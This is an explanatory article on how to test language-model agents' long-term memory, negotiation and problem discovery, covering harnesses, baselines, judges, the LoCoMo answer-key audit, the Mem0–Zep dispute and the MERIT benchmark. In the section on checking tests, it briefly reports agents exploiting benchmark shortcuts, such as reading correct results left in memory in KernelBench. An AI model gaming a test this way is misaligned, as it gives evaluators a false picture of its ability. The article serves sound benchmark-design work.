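# How to measure long-term memory, negotiation and problem discovery in language-model agents

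## What the three abilities are and what a test of them needs

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, messages or moves in a game. Agents now serve as standing assistants with access to a person's mail, calendar and accounts. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened such assistants, called dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists jobs such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, and noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less.

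Suppose the manager of a small office has such an assistant. In November she tells it that the office will sign no contract longer than twelve months. In December it has to negotiate a new price with the internet provider, whose opening offer is a cheap two-year deal. Three weeks earlier, she promised a client some figures by Friday, but she never sent them and has since forgotten. A good assistant remembers the November decision, gets a decent price, and notices the broken promise without being told. These abilities are long-term memory, negotiation and problem discovery, and each is easy to confuse with something that is simpler to test.

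### Memory, negotiation and discovery

Long-term memory is the ability to store information in one session and use it correctly in a later one, even if the information has changed in between. What the agent stores, whether as notes, a database or a running summary, is its persistent memory. The context window is the text a model can read at once in a single call. If all of the manager's correspondence is pasted into a large enough window, a model may well find the November decision, but this doesn't test whether it would have kept that decision in memory. As *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) explains, a long-context model is given its text and the window empties when the call ends, whereas an agent with memory has to decide what to keep. The agent must also use what it keeps, since a note it never reads cannot change what it does. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents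 via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) argues that memory is a selective, compressed record that builds up piece by piece, so a dataset that delivers the whole history in one block does not test it.

The line is less clear in practice. An agent can keep every old transcript and paste them all into the window at the start of each session, which is a workable memory while the history fits. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) includes this "full replay" among the designs it compares. The definition should therefore allow any mechanism. It requires only that the fact reached the agent in an earlier session, that the later session does not supply it, and that the right behaviour depends on it. Behaviour matters because an agent can recall a fact without acting on it. An assistant might answer "twelve months" when the manager asks about her policy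 and still sign the two-year contract.

Negotiation means reaching an agreement with a party whose interests differ and whose limits are hidden, on terms that are good for the person the agent represents, or walking away when no acceptable agreement exists. Fluent, courteous argument is not evidence of this ability, and neither is a high rate of closed deals, because an assistant that accepts every opening offer closes every deal. *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) makes the same point about sellers, who can follow the rules and close many deals while pricing badly. If the provider's reservation price (the lowest it will accept) is above the office's (the most it can pay), the right result is no contract.

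The client's satisfaction is also not enough to show how well an agent negotiated. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of the company's employees. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 when a larger model was the seller and $38 when a smaller one was. The larger model also got higher prices on average, but participants gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings.

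Problem discovery is finding what needs attention without being asked. *TIDE* (2026) gives the defining conditions: the material contains several problems, none of them appears as a request, and the agent does not know how many there are. Its everyday examples include an order held up because someone approved the budget aloud but never wrote the approval down, and two copies of a report with conflicting figures on their way to the same review. People confuse this ability with solving a problem someone has stated. If a user tells the assistant to send the client the overdue figures, the task tests whether it can locate a spreadsheet and write an email, because the user has already noticed the problem. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into searching for the relevant documents, identifying the problem and choosing an action that resolves it, so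 that an evaluator can see where an agent went wrong.

An agent that is good at problem discovery also avoids false alarms. A real mailbox is full of requests that somebody has already answered, tasks that belong to colleagues, and background chatter. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a mistake when an agent presents any of these as work the user owes. An agent that flags every email will flag the broken promise too, so discovery needs both precision (the share of the agent's reports that are real problems) and recall (the share of real problems that it reports).

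### Why a list of questions will not do

The standard test for a language model is a list of questions with known answers. This format depends on each question containing everything the model needs, every model getting the same questions, and the question writer knowing the right answers.

A question that tests memory cannot be complete in itself. The agent received the relevant information earlier, and what remains of it depends on what the agent chose to keep. Replacing questions with practical tasks is not enough to test this. *Momento* (2026) points out that many agent benchmarks run within a single session and ignore whatever came before.

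Two agents that start the same negotiation test soon face different situations, because each offer changes the reply. The result also depends on the counterpart, the other party in the negotiation, which may be a program, a model or a person. A weak negotiator looks skilled against a counterpart that gives in at once. There is also no correct price to look up. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts negotiation with mathematics and code, where a checker can verify answers. The final price is known, but whether it was good depends on what the counterpart would have accepted, which is normally secret.

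In a test of problem discovery, asking "Has the manager missed any promises to clients?" reveals what kind of problem to look for and where. Without such a question, the difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of what is wrong in a real person's files. Pasternak and colleagues add that such files raise privacy concerns and take a lot of work to annotate.

Evaluators therefore construct a past, a counterpart, or a world with problems hidden in it. This also gives them the right outcome, because whoever planted the November decision, set the provider's lowest price and wrote the unanswered email knows what a good assistant would do about each. However, constructed tests are less realistic. A simulated provider concedes according to a rule its designer wrote, and a planted problem is one that its designer could think of. Part of *TIDE* takes a middle course by using snapshots of real software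 projects at moments when several bugs, each reported by an actual user, were present together. These problems are genuine, but the list of right answers includes only the bugs that somebody reported.

### A score belongs to a model and its harness

A model alone only turns text into more text. The harness is the software around it that gives it tools, prompts and memory and runs the test. When the model writes a request to search the calendar, the harness carries out the search and puts the result into the next call. So the harness also affects what the manager would call the model remembering or forgetting. *MedicalHarness* (2026) reduces the harness to three procedures: selecting what the model sees, executing its actions and updating the state, and determining when the episode ends. On this definition, an agent is the model and the harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for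 AI agents* uses the same pairing. It also separates two things that everyday usage calls the harness: the agent harness, which lets the model act, and the evaluation harness, which assigns tasks, records what happens and grades it.

The harness seems to affect scores a lot. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected leaderboard results for a programming benchmark. Changing the harness around a single model moved its score about twice as far as the gap between the best and worst of six leading models in a common harness. A much better model will still win in most harnesses. They limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar strength, but those are the comparisons people usually care about.

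The harness also determines which part of an ability the test can measure. If it silently blocks any offer above the office's budget, every model stays within the budget, and the test cannot show which of them would have overspent. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes the two extremes. Models tie when the harness takes every critical step. They differ when they do everything themselves, but the results then mix a weak model's bad decisions with its clerical errors.

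Memory results depend even more on the harness, because the note file and the search over old sessions are usually parts of it. Averaging results across harnesses would therefore hide much of what the test is meant to measure. What to hold fixed depends on the question. Mishra and Mishra change the memory system under an otherwise identical agent to learn which design works, while Chen and colleagues run every model in one harness to learn which model finds and finishes more work. A single shared harness may favor a model whose habits it happens to suit. A more thorough approach is to test every model in every harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) does this with four models and four harnesses on most of its benchmarks and repeats each combination four times, for 64 attempts at each task. Few teams will want to run a week-long memory test that many times.

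### The steps of a test

Every test of these abilities follows the same steps: state the ability, build the environment, set the answer key, choose baselines and an oracle, score, check the score, and report.

A test needs a precise statement of the ability it measures. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, require that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question. "Handles contracts well" is too vague to check a task against, but "applies a decision from an earlier session when choosing between offers" is specific enough. For example, if the earlier decision was to avoid two-year contracts and the two-year offer is also the more expensive one, the task is bad because an assistant with no memory will turn that offer down and pass. The tasks should also include cases where the agent should hold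 back, as Anthropic recommends for agent tests in general, such as weeks with no broken promises and providers who will never lower their price enough.

A test also needs a suitable environment. In one of Mishra and Mishra's domains, a customer and an agent settle a refund amount in one session, and the customer tells the agent not to pay it yet. A later session calls for the payment without repeating the amount, and a program checks in advance that the amount does not appear in that session's inputs or in the starting records. Testing problem discovery requires a larger environment. Chen and colleagues simulate a whole organisation, whose people, events and documents must be consistent with one another. An accidental contradiction, such as a colleague answering mail after leaving the company, would look like a problem worth reporting, and the evaluator would wrongly mark the report as an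 error.

If the environment involves chance, the evaluator sets a seed, a number that fixes the random draws so that the same case can be run again. With seed 41, for example, the provider always has the same lowest price, whichever agent is being tested. The model's own choices still vary from run to run, so each case needs several attempts.

The answer key is the set of outcomes the test counts as correct. For the internet contract, it might be a signed agreement of at most twelve months at or below the office's ceiling, or no agreement if the provider will not go that low. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an engineer must recommend one of three training runs of a model. The run with the best result used more data than the others, and a company rule allows comparisons only between runs on the same data, so it is the wrong choice. Code works out the correct answer from the simulated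 records, and the agent never sees that answer. A key can be too narrow. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although its solution served the customer better.

A score means little without a baseline, which is the score of a simple method on the same test. The baseline could be the same assistant with its memory switched off, or a buyer that raises its offer by a fixed percentage each round. The most revealing baseline may be an agent that does nothing. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, deliberately includes some airline requests that are impossible to fulfill. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty replies got credit for these requests and outscored an agent built on GPT-4o.

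The oracle, at the other end, is a reference player or condition with information or computation that the tested agent lacks, such as a buyer who knows the provider's lowest price. For *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues compute the best possible play against their simulated counterpart. They call this optimal only for the simulator and make no claim about ideal bargaining between people.

Scoring should be based on what happened, regardless of what the agent says. If an agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", Anthropic's guide recommends that the grader check the database for the reservation. Some outputs have to be read. If the agent reports "client still waiting on Q3 numbers", a list of accepted phrases won't include that wording, but an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, can decide whether this is the planted problem. Chen and colleagues avoid using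 a judge by requiring the agent to cite the record that contains the request. That works when the request is in one identifiable message, but less well when the problem is a conflict between two documents.

Someone then has to check the test itself. This means comparing a judge's verdicts with people's, as Pasternak and colleagues did with two human raters on 100 outputs, and investigating odd results. If every agent fails an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if agents pass only the hard tasks, there may be a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues give an example of a shortcut in KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, which left the correct results in memory where agents could read them.

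Contamination also produces false successes, when the tested model has seen the questions or answers in training or finds them on the web during the test. If the manager's simulated mailbox has been online for a year, a model may know about the broken promise before it opens any email. Keeping the answer key private helps, but it is only one of several defences.

A report should give the model version, the harness, the counterpart or simulated world, the seeds, the number of attempts, and the baseline and oracle scores alongside the agent's. Naming a commercial product as the harness is not enough, because once the product updates, nobody can reproduce a score from the old version. For this reason, *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs every model in its own openly released harness.

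## Testing memory with questions about past conversations

The usual way to test an agent's memory is to give it a long record of earlier conversations and then ask questions about them. For the office manager's assistant, the record might be several months of chats with the November decision somewhere in the middle, and the question might be how long a contract the office will sign. Four tests of this kind come up most often. LoCoMo (2024) is the oldest and is still widely quoted. LongMemEval came out later the same year, and MemoryAgentBench and BEAM appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

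### Building the history, the questions and the grader

The past conversations have to be written before a model can be tested on them. For LoCoMo, Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, gave pairs of language-model characters a personality and a timeline of life events, and had them chat over as many as 32 sessions. Human annotators then edited the chats to keep them consistent with the timelines. A conversation averages 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or about 12,000 English words. That was long for 2024, when earlier datasets stopped at five sessions.

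*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) writes the questions first, then builds the chat history around them. The team listed 164 attributes of a user, such as pets, commuting and job promotions. For each one, a model invented personal background and proposed questions with answers. Most of the questions were poor, so the team kept about 5% of them, usually after rewriting. The team then broke each answer into the facts it depends on and planted each fact in a separate chat session. The model playing the user was told to mention the fact in passing while asking for something else. For example, a user with a new car might ask for help with car insurance. To test whether an assistant keeps up with changes, the team planted an old value in one session and a new value in a later one.

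LongMemEval then mixes these sessions with unrelated ones, half of them simulated and half taken from public chat collections, and gives every session a date. The resulting history can be any length. In the standard version, LongMemEval-S, each of the 500 questions has a history of about 115,000 tokens. In the larger LongMemEval-M, each history has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) object to tests built from unrelated sessions, because such sessions are easy to tell apart and the relevant one is therefore easier to find. Each of the 100 conversations in their benchmark, BEAM, follows one invented user through one storyline, such as learning to invest in property. A model writes a dated plan of the story. A second pass adds a contradiction, a changed fact and a standing instruction to each stage as test material.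 Other models turn the plan into messages and replies. The longest conversations, at ten million tokens, need ten interlocking plans.

BEAM's longest conversations average more than 7,000 turns, too many for anyone to proofread. The people who rated the conversations read 25 turns at the beginning, 25 in the middle and 25 near the end, plus some random turns in between. They could easily have missed an accidental contradiction, which matters because the benchmark grades how agents handle contradictions. A human evaluator did check each of the 2,000 questions against the conversation.

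Hu and colleagues built MemoryAgentBench mostly from existing material. They cut novels, dialogues and labelled examples into chunks and give them to the agent one at a time, each with an instruction to memorize it. They ask the questions after the last chunk. Because building up the memory takes the most resources, they ask many questions about each history. For example, they ask 300 questions adapted from LongMemEval about five long dialogues. The instruction to memorize removes some of the difficulty an agent would face at work, where a manager doesn't say which of her remarks will matter months later.

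An LLM judge usually grades the answers. In LongMemEval, GPT-4o receives the question, the correct answer and the agent's reply, and answers yes or no. Its instructions depend on the type of question. If a fact has changed, a reply may mention the old value as long as it gives the new one as the answer. If the question asks for a number of days, an error of one day passes. Wu and colleagues report over 97% agreement between the judge and human experts. BEAM splits each ideal answer into minimal points, and a judge awards 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. For questions about the order of events, the score also depends on how well the agent's sequence matches the correct one.

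### What the questions look like

BEAM tests ten abilities. The shortened examples below are about a user learning to invest in property. The last column lists the older benchmarks that, according to Tavakoli and colleagues, cover the same ability.

| Ability | Question | Right answer | Also in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | What sum did I say I had set aside to start with? | $50,000 | LoCoMo, LongMemEval |
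| Information update | How much starting capital have I allocated? | $60,000, the later figure | LongMemEval |
| Contradiction resolution | Have I ever been to an investor event? | You have said both yes and no; which is right? | neither |
| Abstention | What did Manuel advise about management companies at the March meetup? | The chats do not contain this | LoCoMo, LongMemEval |
| Multi-hop reasoning | How many banks did I consider for a mortgage? | Two, named in different places | LoCoMo, LongMemEval |
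| Temporal reasoning | How many days separate my first and last viewings? | Two, from 25 to 27 March | LoCoMo, LongMemEval |
| Event ordering | In what order did my concerns develop? | Ten topics in sequence | neither |
| Instruction following | How should I divide next quarter's funds? | An itemized breakdown, which the user once asked for in all budgeting | neither |
| Preference following | How should I compare these properties? | Step by step, with measurable factors, as the user prefers | LongMemEval |
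| Summarization | How have my plans developed? | An account of budget, properties and financing | LoCoMo |

The questions in the first two rows are both about starting capital and seem to come from the same conversation, but they have different answers because they are worded differently. An assistant that overwrites old values gets the second right and the first wrong. One that keeps every value has to work out from the wording which figure the user wants.

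MemoryAgentBench uses four broader categories, two of which go beyond what a user once mentioned. In one retrieval task, the agent reads part of a novel and has to pick which of several events came next. For learning during the test, the agent sees customer messages, each labelled with one of 77 banking categories, and then has to label new ones. Long-range understanding includes questions about detective novels that require combining clues from the whole book. For selective forgetting, the agent reads a numbered list of facts in which later entries contradict earlier ones, and has to answer from the latest version. A simple question is in which country someone created a certain tool. A harder one is where a person's spouse died, which requires two facts, either of which may have changed.

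### Results, old and new

In 2024, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole history in LongMemEval-S, and it answered 60.6% of the questions correctly. Commercial assistants at the time did badly even on much shorter histories. In August 2024, human annotators typed three to six sessions into ChatGPT for each of 97 questions, then opened a new session and asked the question. ChatGPT running GPT-4o got 57.7% right. The same model got 91.8% right when it could read the sessions directly.

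Hu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on MemoryAgentBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best overall score, 49.6%, with no memory system, keeping only as much recent text as would fit in its context window. Among agents built on GPT-4o-mini, the memory products Mem0 and Zep scored 21.1% and 24.0%, compared with 41.5% for a plain keyword search and about 42% for the model with only its context window. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the products. To save money, Hu and colleagues gave them 4,096-token chunks throughout, while most other methods got 512-token chunks on several retrieval tasks, where smaller chunks tend to help.

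No system scored above 7% on the harder forgetting questions. To check whether the questions were broken, Hu and colleagues tried a short version on o4-mini, a stronger reasoning model. It scored 80% with 6,000 tokens of facts and 14% with 32,000. The questions are therefore answerable, and the models fail because the list of facts is too long.

On BEAM, Llama 4 Maverick scored 24.0% on the shortest conversations and 10.4% on the longest, where it could read only the most recent part. Tavakoli and colleagues' own memory system, LIGHT, combines a search over old turns, the latest turns and a running set of notes. It raised these scores to 35.8% and 26.6%. Every model and method scored lowest on contradictions, at about 5% or less in the main comparison. These low scores may not be entirely a failure of memory, because an assistant gets full credit only if it mentions both statements and asks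 which is right, and one that remembers both may pick the more recent.

Scores reported in 2026 are far higher. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) collects them from companies that sell memory systems, including Mem0.

| Benchmark | History | Questions | Early result | Newest vendor scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | about 16,000 tokens | 1,540 of 1,986 in common use | models well behind people (2024) | ZeroMemory 96.1%, Zep 94.7%, Mem0 92.5% |
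| LongMemEval | 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens | 500 | GPT-4o with the whole history, 60.6% | Mem0 94.4%, ByteRover 92.8%, Zep 71.2% |
| MemoryAgentBench | 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens | 2,071 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 49.6% | none listed |
| BEAM | 100,000 to 10 million tokens | 2,000 | LIGHT, 26.6% at 10 million tokens | Mem0 64.1% at 1 million, 48.6% at 10 million |

Memory systems have clearly improved, but so have the models that write the answers, and the vendors used different models, judges and search settings. Mem0 itself warns that the numbers are not a settled ranking. The BEAM figure for ten million tokens comes from only 200 questions, 20 for each ability, so one question changes an ability's score by five points.

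### Three controls

To find out how much of a score is due to memory, an evaluator asks the same model the same questions under three other conditions: with no memory, with the whole history in the context window, and with only the relevant passages.

The no-memory condition gives the model only the question. Its score is the floor, which is often above zero because anyone could guess the answers to some questions. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (Petrov, Gusak and colleagues, 2026) quotes a LoCoMo question about what a character's financial status might be. The expected answer is "Middle-class or wealthy", and the only evidence is his remark that his children have so much while others don't. Abstention questions also raise the floor, because an agent that has forgotten everything will correctly say that it doesn't know. An agent that always said this would score about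 6% on LongMemEval and 10% on BEAM. Tavakoli and colleagues tested LIGHT on ten-million-token conversations with and without its search over old turns. Without the search, its extraction score fell from 35% to zero, but its abstention score rose from 55% to 80%.

MemoryAgentBench keeps the score without memory low in its forgetting task by making the newer facts false, so a model that relies on general knowledge gives the outdated answer. The score without memory also matters outside question answering. *Memory as Belief* (2026) compares memory methods on five benchmarks of agent tasks. The agents averaged about 48% with no memory and 53% to 55% with the best method, and some methods scored lower than no memory on some tasks.

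In the relevant-passages condition, or oracle, the model receives only the sessions that contain the answer. GPT-4o scored 87.0% on LongMemEval this way, compared with 60.6% when given the whole history. The 26-point difference is what it lost by having to find the right passages among everything else. The 13 points it missed even with the right passages must come from mistakes in reading and reasoning, or from the answer key and the judge, rather than from forgetting or a failed search. When Wu and colleagues had the model take notes on each passage before answering, the score rose to 92.4%.

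A real memory system usually scores between the floor and the oracle. Its distance above the floor shows how much the memory contributes, and its distance below the oracle shows how much is lost because facts were never stored, were altered after storage, or weren't found later. Telling these failures apart requires looking inside the memory. Wu and colleagues marked where each fact occurs, so an evaluator can check whether a system's search returns the right passages. In their trial of commercial assistants, ChatGPT generally recorded the facts but often altered them later as it condensed its notes. Coze often failed to record them at all, so it would need a different repair.

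Comparing a memory system with the whole-history condition shows whether it is better than rereading everything. On LoCoMo, rereading scored higher, at least in 2025. *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, an article by Mem0's rival Zep, points out that in Mem0's own experiments the full conversation scored about 73% and Mem0's best configuration about 68%. Mem0 reasonably answered that rereading is slow and expensive. Its paper, *Mem0* (2025), reports token costs over 90% lower than with the full conversation, and latency 91% lower for the slowest responses. A product can be worth buying despite a five-point loss, but buyers need to know both the loss and the reductions in cost and latency to decide.

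All the controls have to use the same answering model as the main test. Mem0's 94.4% on LongMemEval is higher than the 92.4% that GPT-4o achieved in 2024 with only the relevant sessions, but this does not mean that Mem0's memory beats perfect retrieval. A newer model would probably score higher with only those sessions too, and without that score nobody can tell how much Mem0's memory still loses.

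### When the history fits in the window

A LoCoMo conversation takes up a small part of any current model's context window, and a LongMemEval-S history takes up a small part of a million-token window. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) therefore calls LongMemEval-S a test of the context window. It cites results from Mastra, another developer of memory software, for GPT-4o, whose window barely holds the history's 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o scored 60.20% when given the whole history and 84.23% with Mastra's memory system. On this reading, the system's advantage came largely from fitting the history into the window more comfortably, and it should shrink as windows grow. Tanguturi's *ATANT v1.1* (2026) goes further, arguing that a model whose window holds all of LongMemEval or BEAM will pass with no memory system.

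BEAM's shortest conversations fit in the context windows of all four models that Tavakoli and colleagues tested, yet with the whole history none of them scored above 28%. Its longest conversations did not fit. But an agent that scores well on a short history may have kept the right things, or its model may have reread every word when answering. Only keeping the right things will still work once the manager has used her assistant for three years.

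One practical remedy is to use histories larger than the context window of any tested model. The length tier then matters as much as the choice of benchmark. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) reports BEAM results on only the 20 shortest conversations, which fit easily in the window. The other remedy is to limit how much text the agent may retrieve from memory for each question. Mem0 reports using about 7,000 tokens per question on all its tests, compared with more than 25,000 for baselines that read the whole history. With such a limit, even a short history is a useful test, because the agent has to choose what to retrieve.

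### An audit of LoCoMo

In early 2026, Penfield Labs checked LoCoMo's answer key against the conversations and found errors that affect scores in 99 of the 1,540 questions in common use (6.4%). One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation and the image caption mention only a beauty and a red sports car. The car's name comes from a search term that the dataset's creators used to find a stock photo, which memory systems aren't given. Another answer gives a Sunday as the date of "last Saturday". Of the 99 questions, 24 attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. A system with perfect memory would be marked wrong on all 99 and score 93.6%.

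Penfield also tested the judge. It wrote a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to every question, then graded these answers with GPT-4o-mini and the prompts from published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two thirds of the vague answers. This grading rewards weak memory systems, which find the right conversation but none of the details.

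Penfield sells memory software and benefits if the benchmark its competitors use in their advertising is discredited. But it has published all 99 errors and its scripts, so anyone can check them. Petrov and colleagues, who also sell a memory system, report that they had found many of the problems on their own before reading of the 6.4% estimate.

Vendors can report 94.7% and 96.1%, above the 93.6% ceiling for a perfect system, because that ceiling holds only if the judge follows the answer key strictly. A system that correctly answered all 1,441 questions with a sound key would reach 94.7% with credit on about 17 of the 99 flawed questions, and 96.1% with credit on 39. Some of this credit may be deserved. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the date of a charity race, apparently the same Saturday question that Penfield found. The model answered Saturday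 and the key had Sunday. Two human graders followed the key and marked the answer wrong, but the LLM judge followed the conversation and marked it right. A system can also get credit by making the same mistake as the key, or by giving a reply too vague to conflict with anything.

A much weaker system could report the same figures. Suppose the judge accepts all the replies that match the key, a share *p* of the total, plus a share *a* of the others. The reported score is then *p* + (1 − *p*)*a*. If *a* is 63%, as in Penfield's test, a system needs to match the key on only 86% of the questions to report 94.7%, and on 90% to report 96.1%. The 63% figure is an extreme case, because real mistakes are not all vague. If every mistake were specific, *a* would be about 11%, and a score of 94.7% would require *p* to be 94%, roughly the limit that the flawed key allows. The same score could therefore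 come from a nearly perfect system or from one that gets one question in seven wrong. This doesn't show what happened at any particular company, since vendors choose their own judges. But the two-point gap between Mem0's 92.5% and Zep's 94.7% is very weak evidence of which product remembers better, even before accounting for sampling error.

### The missing 446 questions

LoCoMo has 1,986 questions, according to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026). Most people leave out the 446 adversarial questions, which ask about things that never came up, so the right response is to decline. Tanguturi, whose company Kenotic Labs makes a memory system and a competing benchmark, found that the answer key is blank for 444 of them. The scoring program distributed with Mem0's code marks any reply to a question with a blank answer as wrong, so an agent that correctly declines gets the same zero as one that makes something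 up.

Leaving these questions out is better than scoring them this way, and papers from October 2026 still leave them out, including *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026). *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) gives a different reason for doing so. Most of the methods it compares do not support such questions, and it argues that they test the detection of unanswerable queries more than memory. This argument is weak for an assistant that acts on what it remembers, because inventing a policy that the manager never set can be as bad as forgetting a real one.

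The questions are also usable, because a judge does not need a reference answer to see whether a reply declines to answer. Li and colleagues graded them this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% right and GPT-5-nano got 18%, although they scored almost the same on the simplest factual questions. The 1,540-question score does not show this difference.

### The dispute between Mem0 and Zep

Mem0 and Zep sell competing memory systems. In its 2025 paper, Mem0 reported the best results on LoCoMo for its own system and a score of 65.99% for Zep. Zep replied that Mem0 had set up Zep's system incorrectly. According to Zep, Mem0 had labelled both speakers as the user, so the software treated them as one person whose identity kept changing. Zep also said that Mem0 had put dates in the message text instead of the separate field for them, and had made Zep look slow by running searches one after another instead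 of in parallel.

Zep first claimed a score of 84%. Mem0's co-founder objected publicly, in a passage Tanguturi quotes, that both the correct answers and the total must include only the four non-adversarial categories. Zep has since acknowledged a calculation error in its article and corrected the score to 75.14%. It describes this as 10% better than Mem0, a relative difference that amounts to about seven percentage points.

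If Zep's description is accurate, Zep's score of 65.99% reflects Mem0's set-up at least as much as Zep's product, and the mislabelled speakers would be a serious error in a test about who said what. Mem0 was right about the calculation. It also argues convincingly that such scores disagree because they depend on the model that answers, the model that judges, and whether the system reorders its search results before answering. Mem0's leaderboard cites a comparison by ByteRover, a third vendor, which puts Zep at 75.1% and Mem0 at 66.9%. The 66.9% matches an older version of Mem0's product. Since then, Mem0 has reported 92.5% with a new algorithm, and Zep has reported 80% and later 94.7%. Tanguturi lists several users who could not reproduce Mem0's published results with its own code.

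No neutral party seems to have run both products under one protocol. A fair comparison would let each company configure its own system and keep everything else the same, including the answering model, the judge and the number of tokens per question. Petrov and colleagues have invited Mem0, Zep and others to configure their systems for a new dataset, but they have a competing system themselves, and it ranked first on that dataset.

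### Facts that the question does not point to

Even with a corrected key and a stricter judge, LoCoMo would still have questions that are easy because a search for similar words will often find the answer. For example, the answer to a question about a dance style is in the session that mentions dancing. Li and colleagues designed Locomo-Plus to remove this shortcut. They insert a cue into a LoCoMo conversation and, much later, a request that shares no obvious words with the cue but whose right answer depends on it. In their example, a user says they are preparing for an important exam and want few distractions, and long afterwards asks whether to start watching a popular new series. Software discards pairs in which the cue and the request are too similar, and people check that a good reply needs the cue.

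Models do far worse on these items than on the original LoCoMo questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 71.8% to 26.1%. GPT-4o scored 21.1% with the full conversation in its context window, and the three memory systems built on it, including Mem0, scored between 14.9% and 17.2%. The memory systems probably scored lower because they select what to show the model by its similarity to the request, and the exam does not resemble a television series. The judge agreed with human graders about 80% of the time, compared with 90% between two humans, so small differences in score mean little, but Gemini's drop of more than 45 points is much too large to be explained by judging errors.

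Penfield considers the new category a real contribution but points out that Locomo-Plus also includes the original 1,540 questions, with all 99 errors. The new items should therefore be scored separately. They are also closer to tests of how an agent uses its memory, such as the web tasks in LongMemEval-V2.

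## Testing memory by what the agent does later

An agent can usually tell from a question about an old conversation which fact it needs. But when the internet provider's two-year offer arrives, nobody asks about the November decision, so the assistant has to realize on its own that the decision applies. Some newer benchmarks therefore give the agent a job it can do correctly only by using something from an earlier session, then check what it did.

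### One task, from the planted fact to the check

Mishra and Mishra built their benchmark, MERIT, to test memory by what the agent does later. It covers customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In each area, the agent uses tools that read and change a small database. The customer support agent can look up an order, issue a refund, change an address, read the company's policy and send a message. Each session is a separate conversation with a simulated user, and about five sessions involving the same people and orders make up one story.

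In an example of the refund task described earlier, with invented amounts, the customer and the agent agree on a $40 refund in the first session but leave it unpaid. The memory system stores whatever it is designed to store. A later session deals with something unrelated, and in one after that, the customer and the agent change the amount to $55. In the last session, the customer asks for the refund, and the agent can get the amount only from memory. A program then inspects the database. The agent passes if it has paid a $55 refund on that order, and fails if it has paid $40 or only sent a message promising $55.

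The payment must also happen during the last session. Mishra and Mishra added this rule because some agents in early runs paid refunds as soon as the customer mentioned them, and the final session then passed because of the earlier payment. In the pilot of 9,940 sessions, 22 final sessions began with the right result already in the database, and all 22 count as failures. Question-based tests don't have this problem, because answering a question doesn't change any records.

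The change from $40 to $55 makes this a hard task in MERIT's terms. An easy task needs one fact that never changes, and a medium task needs several facts at once, such as the place, day and time of a dinner.

### When memory helped and what it cost

Mishra and Mishra compared an agent without memory to the same agent with five kinds of memory. The success rates below are for hard tasks across three areas of work and three models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5). The hybrid's rate comes from the pilot, which used only GPT-4.1-mini. The costs are for easy support tasks in the pilot.

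| Memory | What the agent receives | Success on changed facts | Cost per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the current session | 0–5% | 0.046 cents |
| Full replay | All earlier transcripts | 100% | 0.126 cents |
| Embedding search | Old passages with a similar meaning | 30–95% | 0.073 cents |
| Summary | A summary that a model rewrites after each session | 80–100% | 0.095 cents |
| Fact store | A list of facts in which new values replace old ones | 70–100% | 0.066 cents |
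| Hybrid | Fact store plus embedding search | 50–80% | 0.111 cents |

Every kind of memory raised success by at least 55 percentage points when the task depended on a single fact that stayed the same. Embedding search had more trouble with facts that changed, because it can return two values for the same fact, such as $40 and $55, without showing which is later. The fact store avoids this problem by overwriting the old value, and a summary usually does the same when the model rewrites it. The hybrid did worse than the fact store alone because its search brought the old values back. Embedding search was also erratic on hard support tasks, where GPT-4.1-mini scored 45%, 90% and 75% on three seeds, so a single run could have made the system look poor or excellent.

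A well-designed memory can still fail if it doesn't store the right facts. An early version of the fact store used hand-written patterns to pick out facts and succeeded on every medium task in IT operations. When Mishra and Mishra replaced the patterns with a language model, the success rate fell to 40%, because the model missed facts that the patterns had caught.

Agents also failed after retrieving the right value. In 55 hard tasks, embedding search returned the latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Mishra and Mishra call the remaining 45% the "ignore rate". The name is a little misleading, because these agents often noticed the memory but couldn't tell which value was current. In the transcripts, they picked the older value, averaged the two or asked the user. The rate is probably somewhat too high, because the program that checks the agent's tool calls for the value misses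 some values written in a different format.

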